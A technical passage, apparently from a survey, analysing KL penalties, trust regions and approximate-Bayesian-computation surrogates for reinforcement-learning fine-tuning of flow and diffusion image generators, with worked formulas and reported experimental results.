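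After any update that changes the step's result, the old and new policies put all their probability on different points. Neither policy has a density, and comparing probabilities instead doesn't help, because the old result has probability 1 under the old policy and 0 under the new one, however small the change. The probability ratio therefore drops from 1 to 0 without giving the optimiser a direction to follow.

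This can happen even when the finished outputs have a perfectly good density, as an ODE flow's normally do.

### How KL grows as the noise shrinks

Adding Gaussian noise to each step makes the KL divergence finite again. Let the policy's next state have mean $a$, the reference's have mean $b$, and both have standard deviation $\sigma$. The normalising constants cancel in the log-ratio:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=\frac{(y-b)^2-(y-a)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

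Under the policy, $(y-a)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ and $(y-b)^2$ averages $\sigma^2+d^2$, where $d=|a-b|$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With more than one dimension, $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the means. The total variation is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The Wasserstein distance for such shifted Gaussians is simply the shift, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, no matter how little they overlap. For a fixed shift of $d=0.1$:

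| Noise level $\sigma$ | KL (nats) | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 1 (to over 500 decimal places) | 0.1 |

The policy has moved by the same amount in every row. KL can even increase while two policies converge. *Gaussian Word Embedding with a Wasserstein Distance Loss* (2018) gives the example of two Gaussians whose means are $\varepsilon$ apart and whose variances are both $\varepsilon^3$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both collapse onto the same point and the Wasserstein distance between them, $\varepsilon$, goes to zero, but their KL divergence is $1/(2\varepsilon)$ and grows without limit.

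These figures are for one step from a given starting point, and the KL between finished outputs can be far smaller. Suppose the starting noise is a standard normal draw, the reference leaves it unchanged, the policy shifts it by 0.1, and both then add noise with $\sigma=0.001$. The KL of the step is 5,000 nats, but the KL between outputs is only 0.005 nats, because the outputs are Gaussians with nearly unit variance and means 0.1 apart. Training code usually sums the KLs of the steps, which Kwon and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the KL between outputs. As the added noise vanishes, this bound can go to infinity while the KL between outputs barely changes.

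If the two policies have different noise levels, the reference's matters most:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_\theta}+\frac{\sigma_\theta^2+d^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}-\frac12.$$

With equal means, the KL divergence of a policy with $\sigma_\theta=0.001$ from a reference with $\sigma_{\text{ref}}=0.1$ is only 4.1 nats. Swapping the two noise levels raises it to about 4,995 nats. A KL anchor therefore adds only a small penalty when the policy becomes nearly deterministic, but a very large one when the reference is nearly deterministic and the policy is not.

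Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found nearly deterministic reference policies in robot control. A neural network trained on demonstrations predicted a small variance near the demonstrated movements and almost none elsewhere, where its predictions were least reliable. The gradient of the KL penalty grows as $1/\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2$, so the penalty pulled the policy hardest toward those unreliable predictions and made training slow and unstable. Setting a minimum variance keeps the KL finite, but Rudner and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the reference should become less certain away from its data. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the data, considerably improved results on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

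### The noise level as a hidden setting

Multiplying the Gaussian formula by the anchor's coefficient gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\beta}{2\sigma^2}\,d^2.$$

When both policies have the same fixed noise, a KL penalty on a step is thus a squared-distance penalty with weight $\beta/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\beta=0.01$, the weight is 0.5 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 5,000 at $\sigma=0.001$. Cutting the noise tenfold makes the anchor a hundred times stronger at the same $\beta$. A fixed KL budget $K$ also tightens as the noise shrinks, because it allows a shift of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

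This happens in ordinary training code. Flow-GRPO, the version of GRPO that many flow-model projects build on, replaces the ODE with an SDE that in theory leaves the distribution of states unchanged at every moment. Let $\tau$ be the noise still left in the image, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. *RAPP3R* (2026), which applies the method to 3D reconstruction, uses the schedule $\sigma_\tau=\alpha\sqrt{\tau/(1-\tau)}$ and sets $\alpha=0.3$. *LaDi-RL* (2026) writes the KL of a step in terms of the velocities that the two networks predict. Putting the schedule into that formula gives

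$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{step}}=\frac{\Delta\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac1\alpha\Big)^2\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The term $\alpha/2$ comes from a correction to the velocity that accompanies the noise, and it has little effect when $\alpha$ is small. Halving $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.15 makes the penalty on a given velocity difference about 3.7 times as large at the same $\beta$. The schedule also makes the penalty vary across steps, so the same velocity difference is penalized 81 times as heavily at $\tau=0.1$ as at $\tau=0.9$.

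Developers have other reasons for choosing $\alpha$. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) varied it without a KL penalty and found that both too little and too much noise harm learning. A value that suits exploration may therefore give an anchor of almost any strength unless developers retune $\beta$. Kwon and colleagues remove the anchor by setting $\beta$ to zero, as do the experiments in *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), a method for few-step image generators.

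Trust regions depend on the noise in the same way. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) shows that the distribution of a step's likelihood ratio depends only on $\lambda=d^2/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the shift and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Under the old policy, the log-ratio is normal with mean $-\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$. If the shift is a tenth of the noise level, about 95% of ratios fall within PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the shift equals the noise level, only 14% do.

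High dimensions make this worse because small shifts add up. Moving each of 65,536 numbers by one hundredth of the noise level gives a KL of 3.3 nats, and the same change to a video of 2,096,640 numbers gives 105 nats. *Wasserstein Bounds for generative diffusion models with Gaussian tail targets* (2024) cites this growth with dimension as one reason to measure error by Wasserstein distance rather than KL.

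Lin and colleagues keep the ratio within a workable range by averaging the log-density over the $N$ numbers instead of summing it, which raises the ratio to the power $1/N$. *Flow-Map GRPO* does the same. For $N=65{,}536$, this is equivalent to computing the ratio as if the noise were 256 times larger. With a clipping range of 0.001, the true density ratio of a step can therefore reach about $e^{65}$ before clipping acts.

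### Two generators without a ratio

Few-step generators often have steps with no noise. Lin and colleagues analysed a sampler that jumps to a noise level picked at random from those remaining on its grid, then adds noise to return to the next level. If the jump lands on that next level, there is no noise to add and the step is deterministic. On a four-step grid, the sampler chooses from four, three, two and one remaining levels, so this happens with probability 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. On average, 52% of the steps are deterministic and so have no likelihood ratio, including every final step.

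Lin and colleagues' version of GRPO therefore scores each step with a different Gaussian, whose variance is never zero. The resulting ratio is exactly 1 when the policy hasn't changed, which clipping requires as a starting point. But the ratio compares likelihoods under a sampler that didn't produce the data, and it also depends on the difference between that sampler's average step and the real sampler's. For this reason, they call it a surrogate.

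A one-step generator's only step is deterministic. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, train one to predict transition states, the short-lived arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier between reactants and products. The model starts from the midpoint between the reactant and product geometries, adds Gaussian noise of 0.1 ångström, and predicts the transition state in a single step. Given the noise, the prediction's distribution is a point mass, so it has no likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues present the usual KL-anchored objective as an ideal, explain that they cannot optimise it, and penalise changes in the network's predicted velocity instead.

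Most of the accuracy tests also used no starting noise and generated a single prediction per reaction. The output distribution for each reaction is then a point mass, and its KL divergence from the original model is infinite if RL changed the predicted position of any atom. RL reduced the average error on one benchmark from 0.122 to 0.111 ångström, so some positions did change. The Wasserstein distance for each reaction is finite and easy to compute, because it is the distance between the two predicted geometries.

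### What developers compute instead

Developers use five kinds of substitute, and must choose a scale or weighting for each. In statistics, the corresponding scale for turning distances into probabilities is called the bandwidth. The score in the last row is the gradient of a log-density with respect to the output.

| Substitute | What the developer computes | What it replaces | What the developer must set |
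|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Gaussian densities of noisy sampling steps | Likelihood ratio, KL anchor | Noise level |
| Softmax over distances | Weights that fall as outputs get farther apart, normalised to sum to 1 | Likelihood ratio | Temperature |
| ELBO differences | Change in a lower bound on an output's log-likelihood | Logarithm of the likelihood ratio | Weight of each noise level |
| Regression to the reference | Squared difference between the two networks' predictions | KL anchor | Cost per unit of squared distance |
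| Learned score differences | Gap between the reference's score and that of an extra network trained on the policy's outputs | Gradient of the KL anchor | Noise levels at which to compare |

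## What does approximate Bayesian computation say about replacing a likelihood by a distance?

Geneticists and epidemiologists often have a simulator that produces artificial data but no formula for the probability of the real data. A developer with an implicit generator is in the same position. The standard workaround in those fields is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which uses a distance in place of the likelihood. ABC theory identifies exactly which likelihood the distance stands in for.

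### How ABC works

ABC estimates an unknown parameter $\theta$, such as a mutation rate, from observed data $x$. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the values of $\theta$ that seemed plausible before the data came in, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to produce artificial data $X$.
3. Keep $\theta$ if the distance between $X$ and $x$ is at most a tolerance $\delta$, and discard it otherwise.

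The accepted values approximate the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Wilkinson (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, describes how Pritchard and colleagues used the method to study the history of human Y chromosomes. They summarised 445 chromosomes in three numbers, one of which was the number of distinct gene combinations (316). They allowed a 10% error in each number, so a simulated history had to have between 284 and 348 combinations to count as a match.

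A softer version keeps $\theta$ with a probability proportional to $K_\sigma(x-X)$, which falls as the distance grows. The kernel $K_\sigma$ is a probability density, usually a Gaussian, and its width $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, write a random simulator as a function that becomes deterministic once its internal noise $z$ is fixed. In that notation, $X=g_\theta(z)$, and ABC replaces the true likelihood with the kernel likelihood

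$$\tilde\pi_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[K_\sigma\big(x-g_\theta(z)\big)\big].$$

A one-step generator has the same form, so the two problems line up almost term by term:

| In ABC | In RL fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parameter $\theta$ | Network weights |
| Simulator | Generator $g_\theta(z)$ |
| Observed data $x$ | A sampled output that has received a reward |
| Tolerance or bandwidth | Noise level or temperature |
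| Kernel likelihood | Stand-in for the policy's density at $x$ |
| Prior over parameters | No direct counterpart |

### The exact likelihood of a noisier model

Wilkinson proves that the soft version of ABC draws from the exact posterior if the real data equal the simulator's output at the best parameter value plus an independent error with density $K_\sigma$. Given a simulator output $X$, the density of observing $x$ is the density of the error, $K_\sigma(x-X)$. Averaging this over $X$ gives the density of $x$ under the noisy model, which is the kernel likelihood. ABC is therefore approximate only when the model is taken to be the simulator without the added error.

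Wilkinson had scientific simulators in mind, so the application to policies is derived from the theorem, as are the results and worked numbers below that have no cited source. For a policy, $\tilde\pi_\theta(x)$ is the density at $x$ of $g_\theta(z)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with density $K_\sigma$. A distance surrogate of this kind is thus a real likelihood, but for a generator that adds noise to its outputs. This density exists even when the original generator's outputs lie on a thin set or at a single point.

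Sometimes the noise is part of the system. One of Wilkinson's examples dates the origin of the primates from fossil counts. The simulator grows a random tree of species, and each species then has the same chance of leaving a known fossil. The tree has no usable likelihood, but the last step is a binomial draw with a simple formula, so using it as the kernel gives exact inference for the original model. Likewise, if a deployed robot adds Gaussian noise to each action, the kernel likelihood with that noise level is the density of the deployed policy. If an image generator adds noise only during training, the kernel likelihood is not the density of the deployed generator, which may not have a density.

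The shape of the kernel also matters. A yes-or-no tolerance amounts to assuming that the error is uniform within distance $\delta$ and never larger. Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, point out that this error model would look odd in almost any other application. A uniform kernel is useless for a KL anchor on a deterministic generator, because any shift moves some of the noised outputs to where the noised reference has zero density, and the KL divergence is infinite again. A Gaussian kernel avoids this because its density is positive everywhere.

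Comparisons between kernels should also use kernels with the same variance. Wilkinson revisits an experiment in which a smooth kernel beat a hard cut-off with the same $\delta$. The smooth kernel's assumed error had only 60% of the cut-off's variance, so it started with less error.

### Clean outputs break the theorem

Wilkinson's theorem assumes that the observed data contain the error. In RL, the "observation" is an output of the old policy, and a developer who scores that output directly leaves out the error.

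If a generator always gives the output $a$ for some prompt and an update moves this output by $d$, the surrogate ratio at $a$ is $e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. This is 0.61 when $d=\sigma$ and never exceeds 1, whereas a true likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 over the old policy's outputs. At the start of an update, $d=0$ and the surrogate ratio is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero and it gives no direction for learning.

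Adding noise to the output before scoring it fixes both problems. The ratio at $a+\varepsilon$ averages 1, and its gradient points toward or away from $\varepsilon$ depending on the sign of the advantage. The objective is consistent only if the reward function also scores the noised output, and the trust region is then valid for the noised generator. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), covered in a later section, instead uses a softmax over distances to compare an output with neighbours generated from slightly different starting noise.

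### A small smoothed KL can hide a large change

The KL divergence between two noised policies is the smoothed KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}_\sigma(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q*\mathcal N_\sigma\,\|\,p*\mathcal N_\sigma\big)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $q*\mathcal N_\sigma$ is the distribution of an output of $q$ after adding Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. The inequality is an instance of data processing: treating the outputs of both policies in the same way cannot make the policies easier to tell apart. Sorting outputs into two bins lowered the KL divergence in the event bound for the same reason.

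The smoothed KL is never larger than the true KL, so limiting it doesn't guarantee a limit on the true KL. Suppose the reference draws a number from a standard normal distribution and the policy rounds that number to the nearest 0.1. The true KL divergence is infinite because the policy produces only multiples of 0.1, which have probability zero under the reference. After Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ is added to both outputs, the smoothed KL is about 0.0000002 nats. Rounding is harmless here, but a penalty on the smoothed KL could also miss a faint pattern that a reward model overrates.

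The result for the event bound is more encouraging. Let $A$ be a set of unwanted outputs, and suppose outputs are one-dimensional for simplicity. The added noise exceeds $5\sigma$ less than once in a million draws, so if the policy's clean output falls in $A$, its noised output is almost certainly within $5\sigma$ of $A$. The reference's noised output can be that close only if its clean output was within $10\sigma$ of $A$ or its noise exceeded $5\sigma$. If the reference's clean output comes within $10\sigma$ of $A$ at most once in a million outputs, then a smoothed KL of 0.08 nats keeps the policy's probability of $A$ below 5.8%. The corresponding bound with the true KL was 5.6%.

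The guarantee therefore still holds for unwanted outputs far from anything the reference normally produces, but it fails for a dangerous dose only slightly above a common one, or a joint angle just past a robot's limit. The required margin also grows with dimension, because noise of width $\sigma$ on each of $N$ numbers has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt N$. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, this is about $111\sigma$.

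### A distance limit does bound the smoothed KL

Write $W_2^2(q,p)$ for the smallest average squared distance between outputs of $q$ and $p$ over all ways of pairing them. A lemma in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (2022) states that

$$\mathrm{KL}_\sigma(q\,\|\,p)\ \le\ \frac{W_2^2(q,p)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

We can prove the bound by pairing each output $y$ of the policy with an output $y'$ of the reference. Adding noise turns the policy into a mixture of Gaussians centred on the $y$'s, and the reference into a mixture with the same weights centred on the $y'$'s. The KL divergence between two such mixtures is at most the average KL divergence between their paired components. For each pair, that divergence is $\|y-y'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the pairing that minimizes the average gives the stated bound. The two sides are equal when the policy and the reference each have only one possible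 output, by the Gaussian formula in *Shifted Composition I* (2023), so the constant can't be improved in general.

If $W_2=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the smoothed KL is at most 0.125 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the noised policies differ by at most 0.25 in total variation. As with a single noisy step, cutting $\sigma$ tenfold makes the KL bound 100 times larger, so a distance penalty controls drift only at a stated noise scale $\sigma$.

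The best pairing is hard to compute, but any pairing gives a valid upper limit. One-step generators offer a convenient one, which is to feed the same starting noise to both networks:

$$\mathrm{KL}_\sigma(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\|g_\theta(z)-g_{\text{ref}}(z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the joint distributions of the starting noise and the noised output. It can greatly overestimate the divergence between the outputs alone. For example, if the reference returns a standard normal $z$ and the policy returns $-z$, their output distributions are identical, but with $\sigma=0.1$ the right-hand side is 200 nats.

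A partial converse also holds. *Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* (2025) uses the triangle inequality to show that removing the noise can increase the Wasserstein distance by only a bounded amount, which for $W_2$ is $2\sigma\sqrt N$, where $\sigma$ is the noise bandwidth and $N$ is the number of values in the output. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) bounds the squared distance between noised distributions by a constant times their KL divergence, under conditions on the reference's tails. Together, these results imply that a small smoothed KL rules out large movements of the distribution as a whole, but not movements on the scale of the noise. The constant depends on the reference and the bandwidth, so the combined bound may be loose.

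### Averaged distances and noisy ratios

The kernel likelihood averages over $z$ before any logarithm is taken. A developer who scores an output by its squared distance from one random draw, or from several draws on average, is averaging the logarithm of the kernel instead. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\log K_\sigma\big(x-g_\theta(z)\big)\ \le\ \log\mathbb{E}_z K_\sigma\big(x-g_\theta(z)\big)=\log\tilde\pi_\theta(x),$$

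so the average score is only a lower bound on the ABC log-likelihood. If the generator's outputs are normal with standard deviation $s$ and centred on $x$, the gap is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}-\log\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\Big].$$

This gap is 0.15 nats when $s=\sigma$ and about 48 nats when $s=10\sigma$. The bound subtracts $s^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for the spread of the outputs, so maximising it favours a generator that produces the same output every time. The kernel likelihood doesn't always do this, because for an output far from the centre it is higher when the generator has some spread.

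*Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (Zivanovic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponentiated average distance of this kind only to find the promising region of parameter space. A second phase corrects the result with a neural network that learns a likelihood ratio from simulations. Distance-based RL methods usually do only the equivalent of the first phase.

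The averaged version can still be useful when someone can check it. Schmon and colleagues tested it on a toy problem with a known posterior, averaging the loss over 15 simulations and tuning the method until it approximately matched that posterior. With 1.5 million simulator calls, it produced the equivalent of more than 11,080 independent samples, compared with about 2,723 for an exact method given the same number of calls. A developer with a one-step generator may have no true density to tune against.

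Averaging the kernel over $M$ draws before taking the logarithm reduces the gap. Roberts and colleagues note that this average is an unbiased estimate of the kernel likelihood. Its reciprocal is biased, however, and so is the ratio of two such estimates. If the true likelihood is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the reciprocal averages 1.33. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the ratio is then a third too high on average.

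Like the noise in Hutchinson's estimator, such errors can be larger than PPO's clipping range. If the logarithm of each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 0.5, only 23% of the estimated ratios fall within the range even when the policy hasn't changed. Using the same noise draws for both estimates makes the ratio exactly 1 at the start of an update, which removes most of this error, but the bias returns once the weights change.

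Bayesian statisticians have a partial remedy that RL lacks. Roberts and colleagues describe pseudo-marginal methods, which accept or reject proposed parameter values using unbiased likelihood estimates and still sample from the exact target. Monte Carlo within Metropolis, a closely related method, samples only from an approximation of the target. PPO has no accept-or-reject step with this property, so noise in its ratios directly affects the update. Pseudo-marginal methods also work badly when the estimates vary a lot, which is common when the internal noise has many dimensions.

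### Bandwidth, dimension and bias

ABC gets closer to the true posterior as the tolerance shrinks, but it also discards more simulations. According to *GenSBI* (2026), a software package for inference from simulations, a main weakness of the method is that acceptance rates fall sharply as the dimension of the data grows.

A simple calculation shows how sharp the fall is. Let the simulator be exactly right, let the data be $N$ independent standard normal numbers, and accept a simulation with probability $e^{-\|X-x\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. The average acceptance rate is

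$$\Big(1+\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-N/2}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, the acceptance rate is 0.4% for 10 numbers and about $10^{-24}$ for 100. For the 12,288 numbers of a small colour image, an acceptance rate of 1% requires a bandwidth about 52 times the spread of each number. That kernel is too wide to reveal anything of interest. Even a policy that collapses completely and returns the average image every time would have a smoothed KL of only 0.0004 nats from the reference.

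Pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so images behave as if they had fewer dimensions. Developers can also avoid the low acceptance rate by reusing the starting noise, which keeps the outputs of the old and new policies close. The score then refers to the output together with its starting noise, as in the paired bound above, and no longer estimates the density of the output alone.

A reward can make bandwidth bias much worse. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) targets the tilted policy that a KL anchor would produce, but replaces the reference's density with a kernel estimate from samples. It proves that this approximate target converges to the correct one in total variation if the reference has a density and the reward's exponential weight is bounded. The first condition excludes a reference whose outputs lie on a set of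 zero volume. Convergence also requires the bandwidth to shrink as the number of samples grows.

At a fixed bandwidth, a small smoothing error can grow into a large share of the target. Suppose the reference solves a task 0.1% of the time, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and $\beta=0.1$. If smoothing moves another 0.1% of probability onto outputs that the reward function accepts but the reference never produces, the tilt multiplies both probabilities by about 22,000 before normalization. Roughly 49% of the target then consists of outputs to which a true KL anchor would give zero probability.

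### Summaries and wrong models

Statisticians usually cope with high dimensions by comparing a few summary statistics instead of the full data. This loses nothing if the summaries are sufficient, meaning they retain all the information about the parameter. Wilkinson points out that nobody can identify sufficient summaries when the likelihood is unknown, and that his theorem does not measure the damage from poor ones because it covers only the error on the summaries themselves.

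In image generation, the counterpart is the distance between feature vectors from another network. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the features is at most the KL divergence between the images, so the policy can change anything the features don't capture without a penalty. If the features are only average brightness and contrast, two very different sets of pictures can have distance zero. A good feature network narrows this gap, but the anchor then depends on what that network fails to detect, just as the reward depends on what the reward model fails to detect.

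A simulator can also be wrong in a way that no parameter value fixes, and then the usual advice to make the bandwidth as small as computation allows may be bad. Schmon and colleagues interpret the kernel as a model of measurement error and argue that a wider kernel can make inference more robust. In their toy problem, the real data had variance 2 while the simulator assumed variance 1. A Gaussian error with variance 1 accounts for the difference exactly, whereas a bandwidth of zero would recover the posterior of the wrong model.

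This problem arises when the training data come from another model or a different sampler, but not when they come from the current policy, which can reproduce its own outputs. A one-step generator, for example, may be unable to produce a given image from a 50-step sampler with any weights. A narrow kernel would then assign that image almost no likelihood before and after the update, and the ratio of two such tiny numbers is little evidence of whether the policy has improved.

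### When a small measured distance means a small true one

The distances so far compare individual outputs. Newer versions of ABC compare a whole sample of $n$ observations with a sample of $n$ simulations. Legramanti, Durante and Alquier (2022), in *Concentration of Discrepancy-Based Approximate Bayesian Computation via Rademacher Complexity*, ask when a small distance between the samples guarantees a small distance between the underlying distributions.

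Each distance they study is the largest difference in average value between the two samples over a family of test functions. If the family contains every function with slope at most 1, this gives the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. A family of smooth functions built from a kernel gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The answer depends on the family's Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$, which measures how closely its functions can match $n$ random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. If the functions can fit pure noise, the distance will show a difference between any two samples, even two from the same distribution.

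For bounded test functions and a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, they prove that as $n$ grows, ABC keeps only parameters whose true distance from the data's distribution is at most

$$\varepsilon+4\mathfrak R_n.$$

Total variation fails this test. Two finite samples from continuous distributions almost never share a point, so the total variation between them is 1 even when the distributions are identical, and ABC rejects every parameter at any tolerance below 1. MMD with a Gaussian kernel satisfies the conditions for any distribution, with $\mathfrak R_n\le1/\sqrt n$. The Wasserstein distance satisfies them when the outputs lie in a bounded region, as pixel values do.

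If the tolerance shrinks slowly enough as $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameters that bring the model closest to the data. This holds if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the prior gives enough probability to parameters near the best one, the test functions are bounded, and $\mathfrak R_n$ goes to zero. With a Gaussian MMD, the excess distance falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors. Even if the model is wrong, so that its smallest possible distance from the data is $\varepsilon^*>0$, the posterior concentrates on parameters at that distance. But if the tolerance falls below $\varepsilon^*$, the algorithm eventually accepts no parameters.

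The concentration inequality behind these theorems also applies at finite $n$, so we can use it to test a single updated policy. With 95% confidence, the true Gaussian MMD between policy and reference exceeds the measured value by at most 1.18 with 64 samples from each, and by at most 0.09 with 10,000 from each. This MMD is at most about 1.41, so a test with 64 samples gives almost no guarantee.

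Estimating Wasserstein distances can take far more data. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures* gives a rate of $n^{-2/d}$ for the squared distance $W_2^2$ in high dimension $d$. At $d=100$, halving the error in $W_2^2$ takes about $10^{15}$ times as many samples. With enough Gaussian smoothing, the rate improves to $1/n$ in any dimension, although the constant can still be very large.

If no two outputs are more than $B$ apart, a certified bound on $W_1$ gives a bound on the smoothed KL. In that case $W_2^2\le B\,W_1$, so the smoothed KL is at most $B\,W_1/(2\sigma^2)$.

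### Where the analogy fails

ABC estimates a parameter that stays fixed while data accumulate, whereas RL deliberately changes the policy's parameters. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) uses ABC within RL, but to infer how the environment behaves, such as how patients respond to treatments in a simulated clinical trial. It then computes a good policy from the result. The policy's probabilities drop out of the likelihood because they don't depend on the environment's parameters, so this use of ABC doesn't solve the problem of an intractable policy likelihood.

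When the policy's weights replace the parameter, each batch of observations comes from earlier weights. The data therefore have no fixed distribution, which violates the first condition for concentration. There is no true value for the weights to approach with more training. The finite-sample test still applies to a frozen policy and fresh samples, but using it repeatedly during training requires a correction for multiple tests.

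RL also differs from ABC in having outputs to avoid, not just observations to match. When an output has a negative advantage, lowering its kernel likelihood improves the objective. The logarithm of a Gaussian kernel has no lower limit, and its gradient grows with distance, so an unclipped log-kernel objective pushes the generator away from that output more strongly the further away it gets. Clipping stops this by removing any further gain once the ratio falls to 0.8, which for a deterministic generator and a clean output happens when the new output is $0.67\sigma$ from the old one.

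The most important difference from ABC arises when a generator's outputs lie on a thin set. Such a generator usually has no finite KL to approach as the bandwidth shrinks, so its bandwidth has to reflect a decision about how small a change in the output should count, and more computing power would not remove the need for that decision. In ABC, a smaller bandwidth brings the answer closer to the one given by a likelihood that exists but is too hard to compute. The same is true of an ODE flow with a proper density.

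## What does a trust region limit when noise is added to a deterministic sampler?

Most developers who train image and video generators with RL make the likelihood computable by adding noise to each sampling step. This gives exact likelihood ratios and KL divergences for the noisy sampler used in training, but not for the noise-free sampler that developers usually deploy. Common training code also averages log-probabilities over the numbers that make up an image, which makes the trust region far looser than its clipping range suggests.

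### From an ODE to a chain of Gaussian steps

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the standard method, and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) presented a closely related one the same month. Developers have since applied the approach to video, speech, 3D objects and robot actions (*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, 2026).

A flow model learns from mixtures of a clean image $c$ and Gaussian noise $n$. At noise level $\tau$ the mixture is $x_\tau=(1-\tau)c+\tau n$, and the network's velocity $v_\theta$ predicts $n-c$. The deterministic sampler starts from pure noise at $\tau=1$ and repeatedly subtracts $v_\theta\,\Delta\tau$. The same prediction also gives an estimate of the noise in the current state, $\hat n=x_\tau+(1-\tau)v_\theta$. The noisy sampler uses it as follows:

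$$x_{\tau-\Delta\tau}=\underbrace{x_\tau-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{2\tau}\,\hat n\Big]\Delta\tau}_{\mu_\theta(x_\tau)}+\sigma_\tau\sqrt{\Delta\tau}\;\varepsilon .$$

Each step follows the flow, removes a little extra estimated noise, and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. If the estimate is right and the steps are small, the noise removed offsets the noise added, and the states at every noise level have the same distribution as under the ODE. Flow-GRPO uses more noise early in sampling and less near the end, while DanceGRPO keeps $\sigma$ constant.

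Given the current state, only $\varepsilon$ is random, so the next state is Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $s=\sigma_\tau\sqrt{\Delta\tau}$. The ratio and the KL divergence of the step then follow from the Gaussian formulas given earlier. Training proceeds like this:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt with the noisy sampler.
2. Score the finished images and compute their advantages.
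3. Give every step of an image the advantage of that image.
4. Compute each step's ratio, clip it as in PPO, and optionally subtract $\beta$ times the step's KL divergence from the reference.

Liu and colleagues trained with 10 steps and evaluated with 40.

### Training with and without the anchor

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5) on GenEval, which checks whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the KL term. Image quality on other prompts, rated by a separate model called DeQA, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the term but only to 4.01 with it. Results were similar when they trained the model to render text. Accuracy was 0.93 and quality 3.66 without the KL term, compared with 0.92 and 4.06 with it.

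When the reward was PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, quality scores barely differed with and without the KL term, but without it the images converged on a single style. Liu and colleagues also report that the anchored runs took longer to reach the same reward, and that stopping an unanchored run early was not equivalent to anchoring it. Early stopping did about as well as a penalty in the language-model experiments on overoptimisation described earlier, but that finding doesn't seem to carry over to image generators.

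Xue and colleagues drop the KL term by default because they saw little difference in performance without it. Their results include some harms that an anchor might have prevented. Training FLUX, a larger image generator, only on an aesthetic score raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt raised GenEval to 0.687, so this reward served as a substitute for the anchor on the one property it measured. Diversity is harder to protect this way, because a reward that scores one image at a time does not measure how similar the images are to each other. In their experiments, different random seeds tended to give similar images after training.

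However, the same aesthetic reward raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521 on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had more room to improve.

Many later methods also omit the KL term or make it optional. verl-omni, an open-source library for this kind of training, lists KL regularization as available depending on the configuration. Without a KL anchor, clipping is the only explicit limit on drift, and that limit resets with every batch.

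### What the path KL bounds

A noisy trajectory is a chain of states from pure noise to the finished output. Its density is the density of the starting noise times the densities of all the steps. The starting noise has the same distribution under both policies, so it cancels from the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:
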